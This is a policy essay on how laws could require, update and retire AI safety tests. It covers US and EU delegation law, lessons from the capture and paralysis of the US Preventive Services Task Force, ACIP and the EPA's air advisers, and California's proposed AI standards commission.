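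Before switching to a new test, the testing body should run the old and new tests on the same models, including some older and weaker ones. The panel could then choose the pass mark on the new test that gives most of these models the same result as the old one. If the panel wants a stricter limit, it should say so and justify it separately. Otherwise a change in how much danger the law allows could look like a technical update. With only ten or so models to compare, the match will be rough.

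An overlap of a few months between the old and new tests is probably enough. During that time, developers should have to run both, since they would presumably choose the easier one if they could. The old test should decide the result unless the panel has already found it unreliable. METR says a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so running two suites would be a burden but wouldn't delay a release for long.

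Testers should also keep each model's full answers. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the program that marks the answers, so Epoch could re-mark the saved answers, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes. The other was in the problem's wording, so Epoch had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. A regulator can't always retest a model, because the developer may have withdrawn it by the time someone finds the error. Epoch also keeps the old version of the test online, clearly labelled, so that readers can see which scores belong to which version.

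What happens to models that passed the old test should depend on why the panel retired it. If the test was saturated, there is no reason to retest a weak model that passed easily. The old test could even remain as an inexpensive first check, with only the models that fail it taking the harder one. If the test had errors or leaked, the problem is more serious, and the testing body should recheck any model whose result might change. If the risk has changed, the old test didn't measure the new danger, so models still in use should take the new test by a set date.

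Developers should still have to test for a risk after a particular test is retired. When the FDA withdraws recognition from a standard, a manufacturer loses a convenient way to prove that its device is safe, but it must still prove that the device is safe. An AI law could likewise tie the duty to the risk rather than to a particular test, so that a developer would always have to show that its model doesn't give novices too much help with making a virus. If the panel retired the 300 questions before it had a replacement, the developer would have to justify its own method to the regulator, with temporary safeguards in the meantime.

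## How much power can the law give an expert body?

Retiring a required test changes what companies must do, so a panel needs legal authority to do it. American and European law let experts advise the government on almost anything. But if the experts' decisions bind companies, both systems require somebody above the experts who can block those decisions.

### How far Congress can delegate

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and Congress can't pass that power on. But it can let an agency work out a law's details, as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits on the agency's authority. Courts apply this requirement leniently. When the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025, it had not struck down a statute on this ground for 90 years.

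That case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies must pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter. In early 2022 it was 25.2% of their projected revenue. The challengers argued that Congress should have capped the rate. Six justices disagreed, because the FCC could collect only what was "sufficient" for the programme and could subsidise only services that were essential, affordable and already widely used.

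The ruling also covers laws that have to keep up with technology. Congress had told the FCC to redefine the subsidised services periodically as technology advanced. The Court accepted this, noting that a programme defined as a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could change the services because the criteria for choosing them stayed the same.

A law on AI tests could use the same structure. It could specify the danger, such as a model that helps novices make a virus, and the criteria for a good test, then order an agency to update the test as models improve. A law that let a panel require any test it considered useful would be much easier to challenge.

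A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative-law blog, suggests that the Court can be this lenient because it has already restrained agencies in other ways. One is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Court used it to reject a climate plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal.

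In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to licensing AI models, and they find that no existing agency has the necessary authority. Congress would therefore have to state plainly that a body may require tests, set pass marks and, if Congress wants, block a model's release, but it wouldn't have to name the tests.

### Why a private body can't have the last word

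In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a replacement that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change.

The FCC relies on a private non-profit company to estimate the subsidy fund's costs, and it rarely changes the estimates. The challengers called this rubber-stamping. The Supreme Court replied that the estimates have no effect unless the FCC approves them, and that it doesn't matter how readily the FCC does so. So a private organisation such as METR could write the required AI tests, and a government agency could accept them all, provided it was free to refuse.

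Courts disagree about how much power the law can give private bodies that also enforce their rules. In 2020 Congress put a non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping and safety rules for thoroughbred racing, with oversight by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held the law unconstitutional in November 2022, as the law firm FBT Gibbons recounts in *Off to the Races* (2026). Congress then gave the FTC the power to repeal, add to and modify the Authority's rules.

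That change satisfied the Fifth Circuit on rule-making but not on enforcement. In June 2026, the court struck down the enforcement provisions for the second time in two years (Thornton, 2026, *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions*). The court had considered the FCC ruling and concluded that it made no difference.

The Sixth Circuit had upheld the whole law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes the court's chief judge, who found that the Authority lacks the final say on either rules or enforcement. Until the Supreme Court settles this, an AI law would be safer if it left investigations and penalties to a government agency.

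### Who must supervise the members

The US Preventive Services Task Force is a government body, but the Senate has never confirmed its members. Braidwood Management, a health and wellness business, objected to paying for some of the services the panel recommends. It argued that people with so much power over insurers were principal officers, whom only the President can appoint, with the Senate's consent. Department heads can appoint inferior officers on their own.

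Two lower courts agreed with Braidwood. Congress had described the panel as "independent" and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. The appeals court reasoned that members couldn't be independent while a political appointee supervised them, and that officers without a supervisor must be principal officers.

In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed the lower court and held, by six votes to three, that members of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force are inferior officers because the Secretary of Health and Human Services supervises them. Until 2010 the members were not officers, because they only gave advice. They became officers when Congress made their A and B grades binding on insurers.

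The Court identified several ways for the Secretary to do this. He can dismiss members at will. Insurers have at least a year before they must comply with a grade, and during that time he can ask the panel to reconsider it, replace members who refuse, or block the grade himself. He can also lengthen that period. He could also issue a regulation requiring his approval before any grade takes effect. The government's vaccine advisers already work under a similar regulation.

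The Court read "independent" mainly as protecting members from undue influence by the universities, hospitals and professional associations they belong to. Even if the word also gave members some protection from the Secretary, that protection would cover only how they reach a recommendation and would not stop him from rejecting it.

The Secretary can't order the panel to give a service an A or a B, and the Court didn't think he needed that power. In practice, he could probably get nearly the same result by appointing members who already agreed with him.

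Careless drafting was also central to the case. The 1999 statute required the director of a health research agency to "convene" the panel but did not make explicit who appoints its members. The Court had to combine that word with a 1966 reorganisation plan to conclude that the Secretary appoints them. A law on AI tests could avoid years of litigation by specifying who appoints the panel and who can overrule it.

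After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Congress probably cannot create a commission whose members the President can dismiss only for misconduct. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners in this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* explains that the Court treated filling in the details of statutes as an executive power, and held that the President must be able to remove the officials who use it. Writing binding AI tests sounds very much like filling in those details. On the same day, the Court ruled against the administration over its dismissal of a Federal Reserve official, but the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed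 director* describes that ruling as narrow.

These limits apply only to federal bodies. States can design panels under their own constitutions, although a commission proposed in California has faced procedural objections.

### Named editions and current editions

A law can also adopt a private body's test through incorporation by reference, where the law cites the document containing the test and makes it binding without reprinting it. The law can cite a named edition or whichever edition is current.

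Citing a named edition of a document is legally safe, but the law goes out of date when the publisher revises the document. OSHA's chemical limits fell behind the ACGIH's advice this way, because most came from the ACGIH's 1968 list.

Citing the current edition solves this problem, because a new edition becomes binding as soon as the publisher releases it. But the publisher can then change what the law requires without any official's approval. In 1996 Pennsylvania told doctors to rate injured workers' disabilities by the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. The state's highest court struck down this requirement in 2017 as an unlawful transfer of legislative power, and the legislature responded by naming the sixth edition. New Mexico's Supreme Court had accepted a similar clause in 1996, so the result depends on the state.

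Federal agencies can incorporate only a named edition of an outside standard in their regulations, so they need a new rule for each update. Congress can adopt future updates in advance. For example, it requires drugs to meet the standards of the US Pharmacopeia, a privately published reference work, including its later supplements. The Affordable Care Act similarly refers to the "current recommendations" of the US Preventive Services Task Force. That clause survived a legal challenge because the Secretary of Health and Human Services can block a recommendation. It would be much harder to defend if it cited the American Cancer Society, a private group whose recommendations the Secretary can't block.

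As a compromise, each new edition of the AI tests could take effect after 60 days unless the agency objects. This would be nearly as fast as having the law cite whichever edition is current, but it might not be entirely safe legally if the publisher is private. Under a similar FCC rule, a proposed rate counts as approved after 14 days, but the Supreme Court stressed that the FCC has already reviewed the figures by then.

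### Making the rule and defending it in court

An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to the important ones and explain its final decision. It can skip the comments if it has "good cause", for example in an emergency. Mark and Scher cite a government survey which found that agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But courts interpret the exception narrowly, and a district court blocked the pandemic mask mandate on public transport partly because the agency had misused the exception. An emergency rule would be hard to justify for replacing a test that everyone expected to become outdated. Congress could instead waive the comment period in the AI statute.

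Agencies also need approval from the White House budget office before they put identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher estimate that this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. An agency can complete most of these steps while it writes a rule, so the delay matters more when it wants to change a reporting form later. A rule that applies to a whole industry counts as covering ten companies, even if fewer than ten build the most advanced models.

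Once the rule is final, companies can sue. Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. That year, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

Suppose the virology law covers help to "novices", and a developer argues that biology graduates don't count. A judge would now decide what the word means. The judge would still give the agency's view some weight if it was thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time, so a panel should keep its interpretation of the statute stable even when it changes the tests. Congress could also write "novices, as the agency defines them", which would leave more of the decision to the agency.

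*Loper Bright* makes much less difference to scientific questions, such as whether a study of novices measures the danger better than a quiz. On these questions, a court asks whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision rationally, and judges tend to be most deferential when the science is new. A panel that publishes its evidence grades and reasons would help the agency a good deal in such a case.

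Secret test questions raise the issue of fair notice, because American courts won't let an agency punish a company under a rule the company couldn't have understood in advance. A test with secret questions can probably meet this requirement if developers know what it measures, how testers score it and what the pass mark is. Agencies usually also have to publish the technical data behind a rule, so the evidence that the test works would have to be public even if the questions stayed secret.

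A test that can keep a model off the market might also face a free-speech challenge. No binding precedent settles whether the First Amendment protects AI models. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that it does, and to include the safeguards courts expect when the government licenses speech: clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

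The last safeguard conflicts with the stricter evidence standard in the virology example, which required the developer to prove that uplift was less than three. Mark and Scher think courts could treat safety tests as regulating what a model does, in which case these safeguards might not be necessary. If they are wrong, the law would usually favour release when the evidence is uncertain.

### What EU law allows

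The EU's main limit on delegation comes from a 1958 case. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. Under the Meroni doctrine, an EU institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court can check against objective criteria, but not broad discretion that amounts to making policy.

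The Court of Justice applied this more generously in 2014. The UK had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because ESMA could use it only against a serious cross-border threat that national regulators had failed to deal with, had to consult others first, and could impose only temporary bans.

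By this reasoning, an EU agency of AI experts could probably choose the study that best measures a danger defined in the law, but deciding how much added danger the public should accept looks much more like policy.

If a law allows it, the Commission can also change details by delegated act. Under the AI Act, Parliament and the Council have three months to block one, or six if either asks for more time. A committee of national officials votes on implementing acts, which set out how a law applies, and Parliament cannot veto them.

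Neither kind of act can change a law's essential elements. The three cities that challenged Europe's road-emissions tolerance won at first because the court considered the emission limits essential, so the Commission could not loosen them through a committee. A higher court overturned that ruling for a different reason, without settling whether the limits were essential. An AI law should therefore state whether the Commission may change a pass mark.

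Private bodies write harmonised standards, but the standards have legal effects. In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier whose crushed stone had swollen under a Dublin youth centre and cracked it. The Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard for such material was part of EU law and that the Court could interpret it. The ruling gave the Commission a strong reason to check standards more carefully before approving them, which takes time.

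Standards bodies also sell their standards. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that puts legal documents online, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused, citing copyright. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because the standards are part of EU law and people should be able to read the law. A harmonised standard for AI tests may therefore have to be disclosed, so it could describe how to choose and score secret test questions but shouldn't contain them.

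### One revision by two routes

Suppose a panel recommends replacing the 300 virology questions with a computer-based study of novices, and the design is ready. Assume also that Congress has already authorised a US agency to make the change by rule, and that EU law names the test in an annex that the Commission can amend by delegated act. The table gives the estimated shortest realistic time for each step, in months, if nobody sues.

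| Step | US rule | EU delegated act |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the change and the reasons for it | 2 | 2, including consultation of national experts |
| White House review of the proposal | 1 | None |
| Public comment | 1 | 1 |
| Consider the comments and write the final text | 2 | 1 |
| Final political check | 1, by the White House | 3, by Parliament and the Council |
| Wait before the change takes effect | 1 | 1 |
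| Total | 8 | 8 |

American officials need longer to write the final text because a court can overturn the rule if they ignore an important comment. If both White House reviews took the full 90 days, the American total would be 12 months. If Parliament or the Council asked for more time, the European total would be 11 months. Even if the process took only eight months, models could do tasks about four times as long by the end of it, on the trend that Britain's AISI estimated.

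In the United States, a lawsuit could delay a rule for years, because a court can suspend the rule while it hears the case. Companies normally have six years to sue, and since a 2024 ruling that period starts only when the rule first harms them. A developer founded in 2030 could therefore challenge a 2027 rule as late as 2036. Congress can set a shorter deadline, such as the 60 days it set for many rules under the Clean Air Act. In the EU, the deadline is about two months, and a challenged act normally stays in force during the case.

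Both routes could be shorter. Exempting the American rule from White House review would save two months. In the EU, using an implementing act would save about the same, because a committee vote can take a month instead of three. A harmonised standard would be much slower, judging by the delays to the standards for high-risk AI.

The agency would save the most time by putting only the method for replacing tests through the full procedure. The statute would then let it replace a worn-out test with another valid one on 30 days' notice, which could shorten the whole change to about two months. This should be defensible as long as the new test measures the same danger equally strictly.

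### The official who can say no

A panel's decisions can lawfully bind companies because a politician has the power to overrule them, but that power also lets the politician protect a favoured company from a test. In *Braidwood* the Court quoted an earlier statement that the threat of dismissal creates a "here-and-now subservience" in an officer, and counted that subservience as a reason to uphold the arrangement.

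A good argument for this is that voters can punish a President whose appointee accepts a bad pass mark. But members who expect to lose their seats over a recommendation may weaken it before anyone outside the panel sees it, and voters then have nobody to blame.

A purely advisory panel avoids most of this problem, because its members aren't officers and nobody has to supervise their conclusions. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires American advisory committees to hold open meetings and have a balanced membership. Congress exempted the Task Force from that law, according to the Congressional Research Service. An advisory panel on AI tests could be more open than the Task Force, though developers could ignore its advice until the agency acted.

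If the panel's decisions are binding, the law can still require that any overruling be public. The panel could publish its recommendation before the official responds. The official could then block it within 30 days, but would have to publish scientific or policy reasons for doing so. If he didn't respond in that time, the recommendation would count as approved. This seems compatible with *Braidwood*, because the Court requires only that the official be free to review decisions, even if he doesn't review each one.

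The EU already has a similar arrangement in finance. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafts technical standards, and the European Commission has three months to decide whether to adopt them. If the Commission wants changes, it must send the draft back with its reasons, and ESMA has six weeks to respond before the Commission makes the final decision.

A veto would also be much less useful to a developer if the old test had already lapsed, because blocking the new test would not bring back the old, easy one.

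None of these rules protects the members. An official who doesn't want to explain a veto can replace them or stop them from meeting. Within two weeks of the *Braidwood* ruling, the Secretary had postponed the Task Force's next meeting.

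## What happens when a panel is captured or dismantled?

The Task Force did not hold another full meeting until November 2026. The Supreme Court had just confirmed that the Task Force's grades could bind insurers, but the Task Force couldn't approve new grades without meeting. Two other American panels, on vaccines and air quality, have also lost their members or stopped meeting after a change of government. In all three cases, the politicians in charge found it easier to change the panel than to overrule its advice.

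### Twenty months without a meeting

The Task Force normally meets three times a year to vote on recommendations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled the July 2025 meeting, a government shutdown prevented the November meeting, and HHS postponed the March 2026 meeting without explanation.

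*U.S. Preventive Services Task Force at a Crossroads*, by former panel chairs Krist and Barry, counts five new recommendations in 2025, compared with the usual 20 or more, and none in 2026 as of May. They say members still met every week to prepare recommendations but couldn't issue them without a formal meeting.

The existing grades stayed in force, so the more than 150 million people whose insurance depends on them kept their free services, but updates were held up. A draft on vitamin D and calcium had been waiting since 2024. The panel also reports gaps in the evidence to Congress every year, and the National Institutes of Health considers them when it plans research funding, so a panel that doesn't meet is slower to tell funders which studies it needs. Between 2010 and 2019, new evidence let the panel replace eleven insufficient-evidence findings with grades.

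In May 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed the panel's chairs. HHS then invited nominations from specialists such as cardiologists, radiologists and surgeons, although the panel had traditionally consisted of primary-care clinicians. Seventeen senators complained that the nomination period had shrunk from about a year to one month. They also noted that the agency that supports the panel had lost about 80% of its staff. KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee* reports that Kennedy appointed eight new members, half the panel, on 17 September.

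Supporters of the overhaul argue that the old panel was too slow and too cautious, and that a new one could offer more preventive care to more people. Critics answer that specialists tend to recommend too much screening. Stein (2026) reports in *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members* that these critics fear more false alarms and risky follow-up procedures. Primary-care doctors see healthy patients as well as sick ones, so they may be better at noticing these harms.

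The Cancer Letter's *Four of eight new USPSTF members allowed to keep financial conflicts* (2026) reports that half the new members received waivers for financial conflicts. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) says that all 16 members now serve under conflict waivers, whereas HHS used to ask candidates to sell the conflicting investments. The larger figure may include non-financial conflicts. AcademyHealth is a health research group that campaigns for the Task Force, so it isn't neutral, but its account of the November meeting is fairly balanced.

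It praises members for asking whether each service does more good than harm to people without symptoms, and welcomes the fact that much of the meeting was livestreamed. But some members said HHS officials had edited the panel's recommendation on cervical cancer screening, including by removing references to race and ethnicity. When members asked whether the text could go back for public comment, they were told the changes were only editorial. The public can't judge who was right without seeing both versions.

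The next morning, members heard from three outside experts chosen by agency staff to speak on topics "in the news". All three disclosed advisory work for drug companies, and no systematic review accompanied their talks. HHS says the presentations have no influence on the panel's topics or conclusions. Several members had objected in advance, which suggests the new panel is not simply following orders.

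### A vaccine committee that can't meet

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, and most private insurers must cover the ones it recommends. In June 2025, Kennedy removed all 17 members. According to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, his reason was their financial ties to the drug industry. Kennedy used to lead The Defender's publisher, Children's Health Defense, which is critical of vaccines. Siri writes in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the former members also promoted vaccines with little regard for safety.

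The charge about financial ties was out of date. Kanter and colleagues found in a 2025 study in the medical journal *JAMA* that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict of interest had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

The new committee voted to weaken recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on Covid-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC also reduced the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued. On 16 March federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the CDC's change, suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments and set aside the committee's votes. He ruled that Kennedy had ignored the legal requirement for a balanced committee and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people.

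The government appealed only the part of the ruling about the appointments. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) describes the October hearing, where the appeals court's chief judge said Murphy hadn't explained his authority to block the members. Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, questioned how a judge could assess the qualifications of vaccine experts.

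The committee hasn't met since December 2025. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that any new committee would end up back in court. Siri, who supports the removals, rejects this explanation, saying HHS could have appointed a new committee at any time. HHS began seeking nominations in October, and Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* lists the next scheduled meeting as 24 February 2027.

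*RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* (Money Talks News) describes how this affected one product. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new kind of flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. Without a recommendation from ACIP, private insurers don't have to cover it, and some patients have paid for it themselves. Medicare covers it because Congress put flu vaccine coverage into law. Older vaccines remain free, and the insurers' trade association has promised that its members will continue through 2027 to cover those ACIP recommended.

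States have tried to fill the gap. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in 2025 to issue their own vaccine advice. By December 2025, eight states required the insurers they regulate to cover more vaccines than federal law requires. Those laws don't apply to employers that insure their own staff, which cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through work. Attorneys general from more than a dozen states have also sued over the vaccine changes, and New York joined them shortly before the October hearing, according to The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*.

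### The air-quality advisers

Malone and Malone argue in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that what Kennedy did had precedent, since earlier administrations had also replaced whole committees of scientists. Robert Malone has a stake in the dispute because Kennedy appointed him to ACIP. But the EPA's history supports his point about precedent and shows how much a change of members can matter.

In October 2017 the head of the EPA, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists from the agency's advisory committees if they received its research grants. He said the grants compromised their independence, but he didn't bar scientists with industry funding. The EPA dropped the policy in 2020 after losing in court.

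His successor, Andrew Wheeler, made a more important change in 2018. He dismissed the group of about 20 specialists who were helping the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee review the limit on fine particles, which can cause heart and lung disease. The committee has only seven members, so it relies on such groups for its reviews. The following year, it told Wheeler that it lacked some of the expertise it needed and asked for the specialists back, but he gave it a pool of consultants instead.

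Most of the committee then recommended keeping the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and the EPA kept it in 2020. But in October 2019 the dismissed specialists had met on their own, reviewed the same evidence, and concluded that the limit should be between 8 and 10.

In 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA head, dismissed every member of the agency's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee and appointed a new panel. Most of the new members supported an annual limit on fine particles of 8 to 10 micrograms per cubic meter, and in 2024 the EPA set it at 9. The agency estimated that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. The Trump administration removed the Biden-era advisers in 2025.

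The new committee had some evidence the old one lacked, but the dismissed specialists had reached the same range without it, so the evidence can't explain the whole difference. The choice of members seems to have mattered a great deal. The case also complicates the view that dismissals are wrong in principle, because Regan's dismissals led to a result that agreed with the specialists. One of the advisers he removed sued unsuccessfully, claiming that the new committee was unbalanced.

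### How much does industry money change votes?

Industry influence is harder to detect than a mass dismissal. The best evidence of it comes from the FDA's drug advisory committees, where researchers can compare members' financial ties with their votes.

Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict in 73% of them, but recusals were rare. The link between conflicts and votes was weak, and excluding everyone with a conflict wouldn't have changed the outcome of any vote.

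Pham-Kanter (2014) compared the votes of almost 1,400 committee members over 15 years by type of financial tie. Members without ties voted for the company's drug about 52% of the time. Those with ties only to that company did so 63% of the time, and those who had served only on that company's advisory boards did so 84% of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. People may join a company's advisory board because they already like its products, so the money didn't necessarily cause the votes. But a panel would have good reason to exclude a member with an exclusive tie either way.

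Disclosure before a vote also misses payments that come afterwards. In 2018 the journal *Science* examined 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drugs. In the few years after advising, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in income or research funding from the makers of drugs their panels had backed, or from competitors. An adviser who expects such payments has a reason to please drug companies even with no current conflict to declare.

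Standards committees have a different problem, because companies openly send their own staff. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the European committee writing the AI Act's harmonised standards. About 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society, according to its 2025 report *Bias baked in*. These figures don't show that companies decided what the standards say, and the committee needs engineers who know how AI systems work. But attending for years is expensive, and companies can pay for it much more easily than charities.

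### Why AI panels are easier to capture

An AI panel would have fewer independent experts to choose from. The people who know most about testing advanced models often work for the developers, used to work for them or hope to. Academic researchers may depend on the developers for funding or access to models.

Outside testers also depend on AI companies. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that assessors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. This pressure could affect which tests even an honest assessor proposes or how strongly it words a warning. CalMatters reported the testimony alongside a proposal to consider having state officials, instead of developers, assign the assessors.

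The pressure is probably worse than in medicine. A drug company that wants approval must give the FDA its trial data, even if it dislikes the advisers. An AI assessor that relies on voluntary access may have nothing to assess if the company refuses. Only a handful of companies lead AI development, so an assessor that displeases one of them could also lose a large share of its work.

Excluding everyone with a tie might leave too few people who understand the tests, but letting them all in and relying on recusal can make tests harder to approve. Suppose an AI panel copied the Task Force's voting rule, which requires 11 votes out of 16. If three members were recused and the threshold stayed the same, 11 of the remaining 13 would have to agree. A company could then make a test harder to approve by hiring a few panel members as consultants. The panel should therefore exclude recused members when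 calculating the required majority, and replace members who often have to recuse themselves.

### Are these technical questions at all?

Some critics object to expert panels even when the experts are honest. They argue that panels settle questions of value as if they were technical questions, and so take decisions away from voters. The 2009 mammography dispute is a good example.

The evidence review for the Task Force estimated that screening reduced deaths from breast cancer by about 15% among women in their forties and 14% among women in their fifties. Because the disease is less common among younger women, doctors would have to invite about 1,904 women in their forties to screening to prevent one death, compared with 1,339 in their fifties. False alarms were also more common among the younger group. The Task Force gave screening a B for women in their fifties and a C for women in their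 forties, and Congress later set aside the C.

As with prostate screening, the grade depends on more than the numbers. A voter who cared little about false alarms could want insurers to pay for both groups, and Congress in effect took that view.

This seems defensible as a decision about coverage, though supporters of independent panels often treat it as political interference in science. Congress voted openly and targeted one set of recommendations. It didn't dismiss the panel or make it change its findings, so doctors and patients could still read what the experts thought. In 2024 the Task Force gave a B grade to screening every other year from age 40, partly because breast cancer had become more common among women in their forties. That doesn't prove Congress was right in 2009, when the evidence was different.

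But the override had a serious flaw: it had no expiry date. A similar override for an AI test could outlast several generations of models, so it should end after a year unless the legislature renews it.

The same objection can also support changing the members. AcademyHealth says that replacing the reviewers doesn't create new science when research hasn't answered a question. That is true of the evidence, but a grade also depends on how members weigh benefits against harms. An elected government could reasonably want a panel that accepts more false alarms to find more cancers. When it does this through appointments, though, its choice of values looks like a scientific finding, and nobody has to defend it.

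For AI tests, this supports the earlier suggestion that elected officials, or a regulator who answers to them, should set the pass mark. If they want to let models give novices more help with virology, they can publicly raise the limit. They would then have less reason to look for experts who will call a dangerous model safe.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

| Safeguard | Task Force | ACIP | EPA's air advisers |
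|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms | Failed: eight seats filled at once | No help against removing everyone | No help against removing everyone |
| Shared appointment | Would have limited the changes | Would have limited the changes | Would have limited the changes |
| Removal only for cause | Probably unlawful while its grades are binding | Might have stopped the removals | Might have stopped the removals |
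| Recusal | Handled some conflicts | Little help | Little help |
| Published reasons | Would have exposed the edits | Would have helped outsiders judge the changes | Would have helped outsiders judge the changes |
| Protected staff and funding | Would have helped a great deal | Little help | Would have helped keep the specialists |

Staggered terms are supposed to stop one official from choosing most of a panel. The Task Force has 16 members who serve four-year terms, so about four seats should open every year. But the Secretary can dismiss members at will, or leave seats empty and then fill them all at once. A law could require him to fill each vacancy within 90 days and let members whose terms have ended stay until their successors arrive.

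Dividing the power to appoint members would probably have helped most. If Kennedy had controlled only a third of ACIP's seats, he could have added members who shared his doubts about vaccines, but they would have had to persuade the others. The Constitution limits this option for a federal panel with binding powers, but Congress could require the Secretary to choose from lists drawn up by several outside bodies, such as the National Academy of Sciences. On a purely advisory panel, congressional leaders could appoint some members directly.

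Allowing members to be removed only for cause would directly protect panels from mass dismissals, but the Supreme Court's recent decisions probably rule this out for federal panels whose decisions bind companies. It would also protect a captured panel as firmly as an honest one. Under such a rule, EPA Administrator Michael Regan could not have replaced the agency's air advisers.

Recusal works against individual conflicts of interest. *Kennedy & crew's chaos, conflicts of interest, mixed messages* (Schwitzer, 2026) notes that three of the Task Force's new members sat out the discussion of cervical cancer screening. But recusal does nothing about an official who chooses members for their opinions, and it is hard to check when disclosures are secret. The head of the agency that supports the Task Force has said the agency won't post members' financial conflicts. An AI panel should publish every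 waiver and recusal, and bar members from working for developers for a year or two after they leave.

Publishing reasons takes little effort and would have settled the argument about the cervical cancer text. If an official changes a panel's words, the law should require both versions to appear side by side. But requiring reasons wouldn't have stopped the dismissals, because Kennedy did give a reason for removing ACIP's members.

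A panel's money and staff need protection from the government as well as from industry. Fees from AI developers could fund a panel, as long as developers couldn't withhold them from a panel they disliked. But the Task Force's problem was the government's control of its staff and calendar. Congress could set the budget for several years at a time and let the panel hire its own secretariat and call its own meetings. A bill that Senator Angus King introduced in November 2026 would be a step toward this. According to his office's *King Bill Codifies and Prevents Conflicts of Interest* (2026), the bill would write into law standards for how often the Task Force meets, along with its traditional requirements for members' expertise and freedom from conflicts.

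Lawsuits are an unreliable substitute for these protections. Challengers used the balance requirement to block Kennedy's appointments to ACIP, at least for now, but the same argument failed against Regan's appointments at the EPA. It can't be used to defend the Task Force, which Congress exempted from the law that requires balance. The successful ACIP lawsuit also left the country with no working vaccine committee. A statute could prevent that by returning the previous members to their seats whenever a court suspends their replacements.

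A paralysed panel would do more harm in AI than in preventive medicine, because AI tests go out of date much sooner. If tests lapsed unless the panel renewed them, a hostile official could get rid of a good test by cancelling meetings. If the panel can't meet, the government testing body should therefore be able to renew or replace the test for six months at a time. If it does neither, developers should have to keep the strictest safeguards they used under the old test until the panel is working again.

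## What expert bodies have been proposed for AI?

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a standing, seven-member expert commission to write standards for assessing AI systems and keep them up to date. The bill no longer included the commission when the state Senate gave it final approval on 30 August 2026, by 37 votes to none.

Most proposals for AI, including this one, rely on outside assessors to test or audit models. The proposals differ mainly in who writes the tests and who can require a test to be replaced.

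### The commission in the draft

The version that reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 1 July had two tiers of standards. A minimum compliance standard would show whether an AI system met the requirements of California law. An advanced safety standard would show whether it substantially exceeded those requirements and reflected emerging best practice. The state would designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would specialise in the advanced tier.

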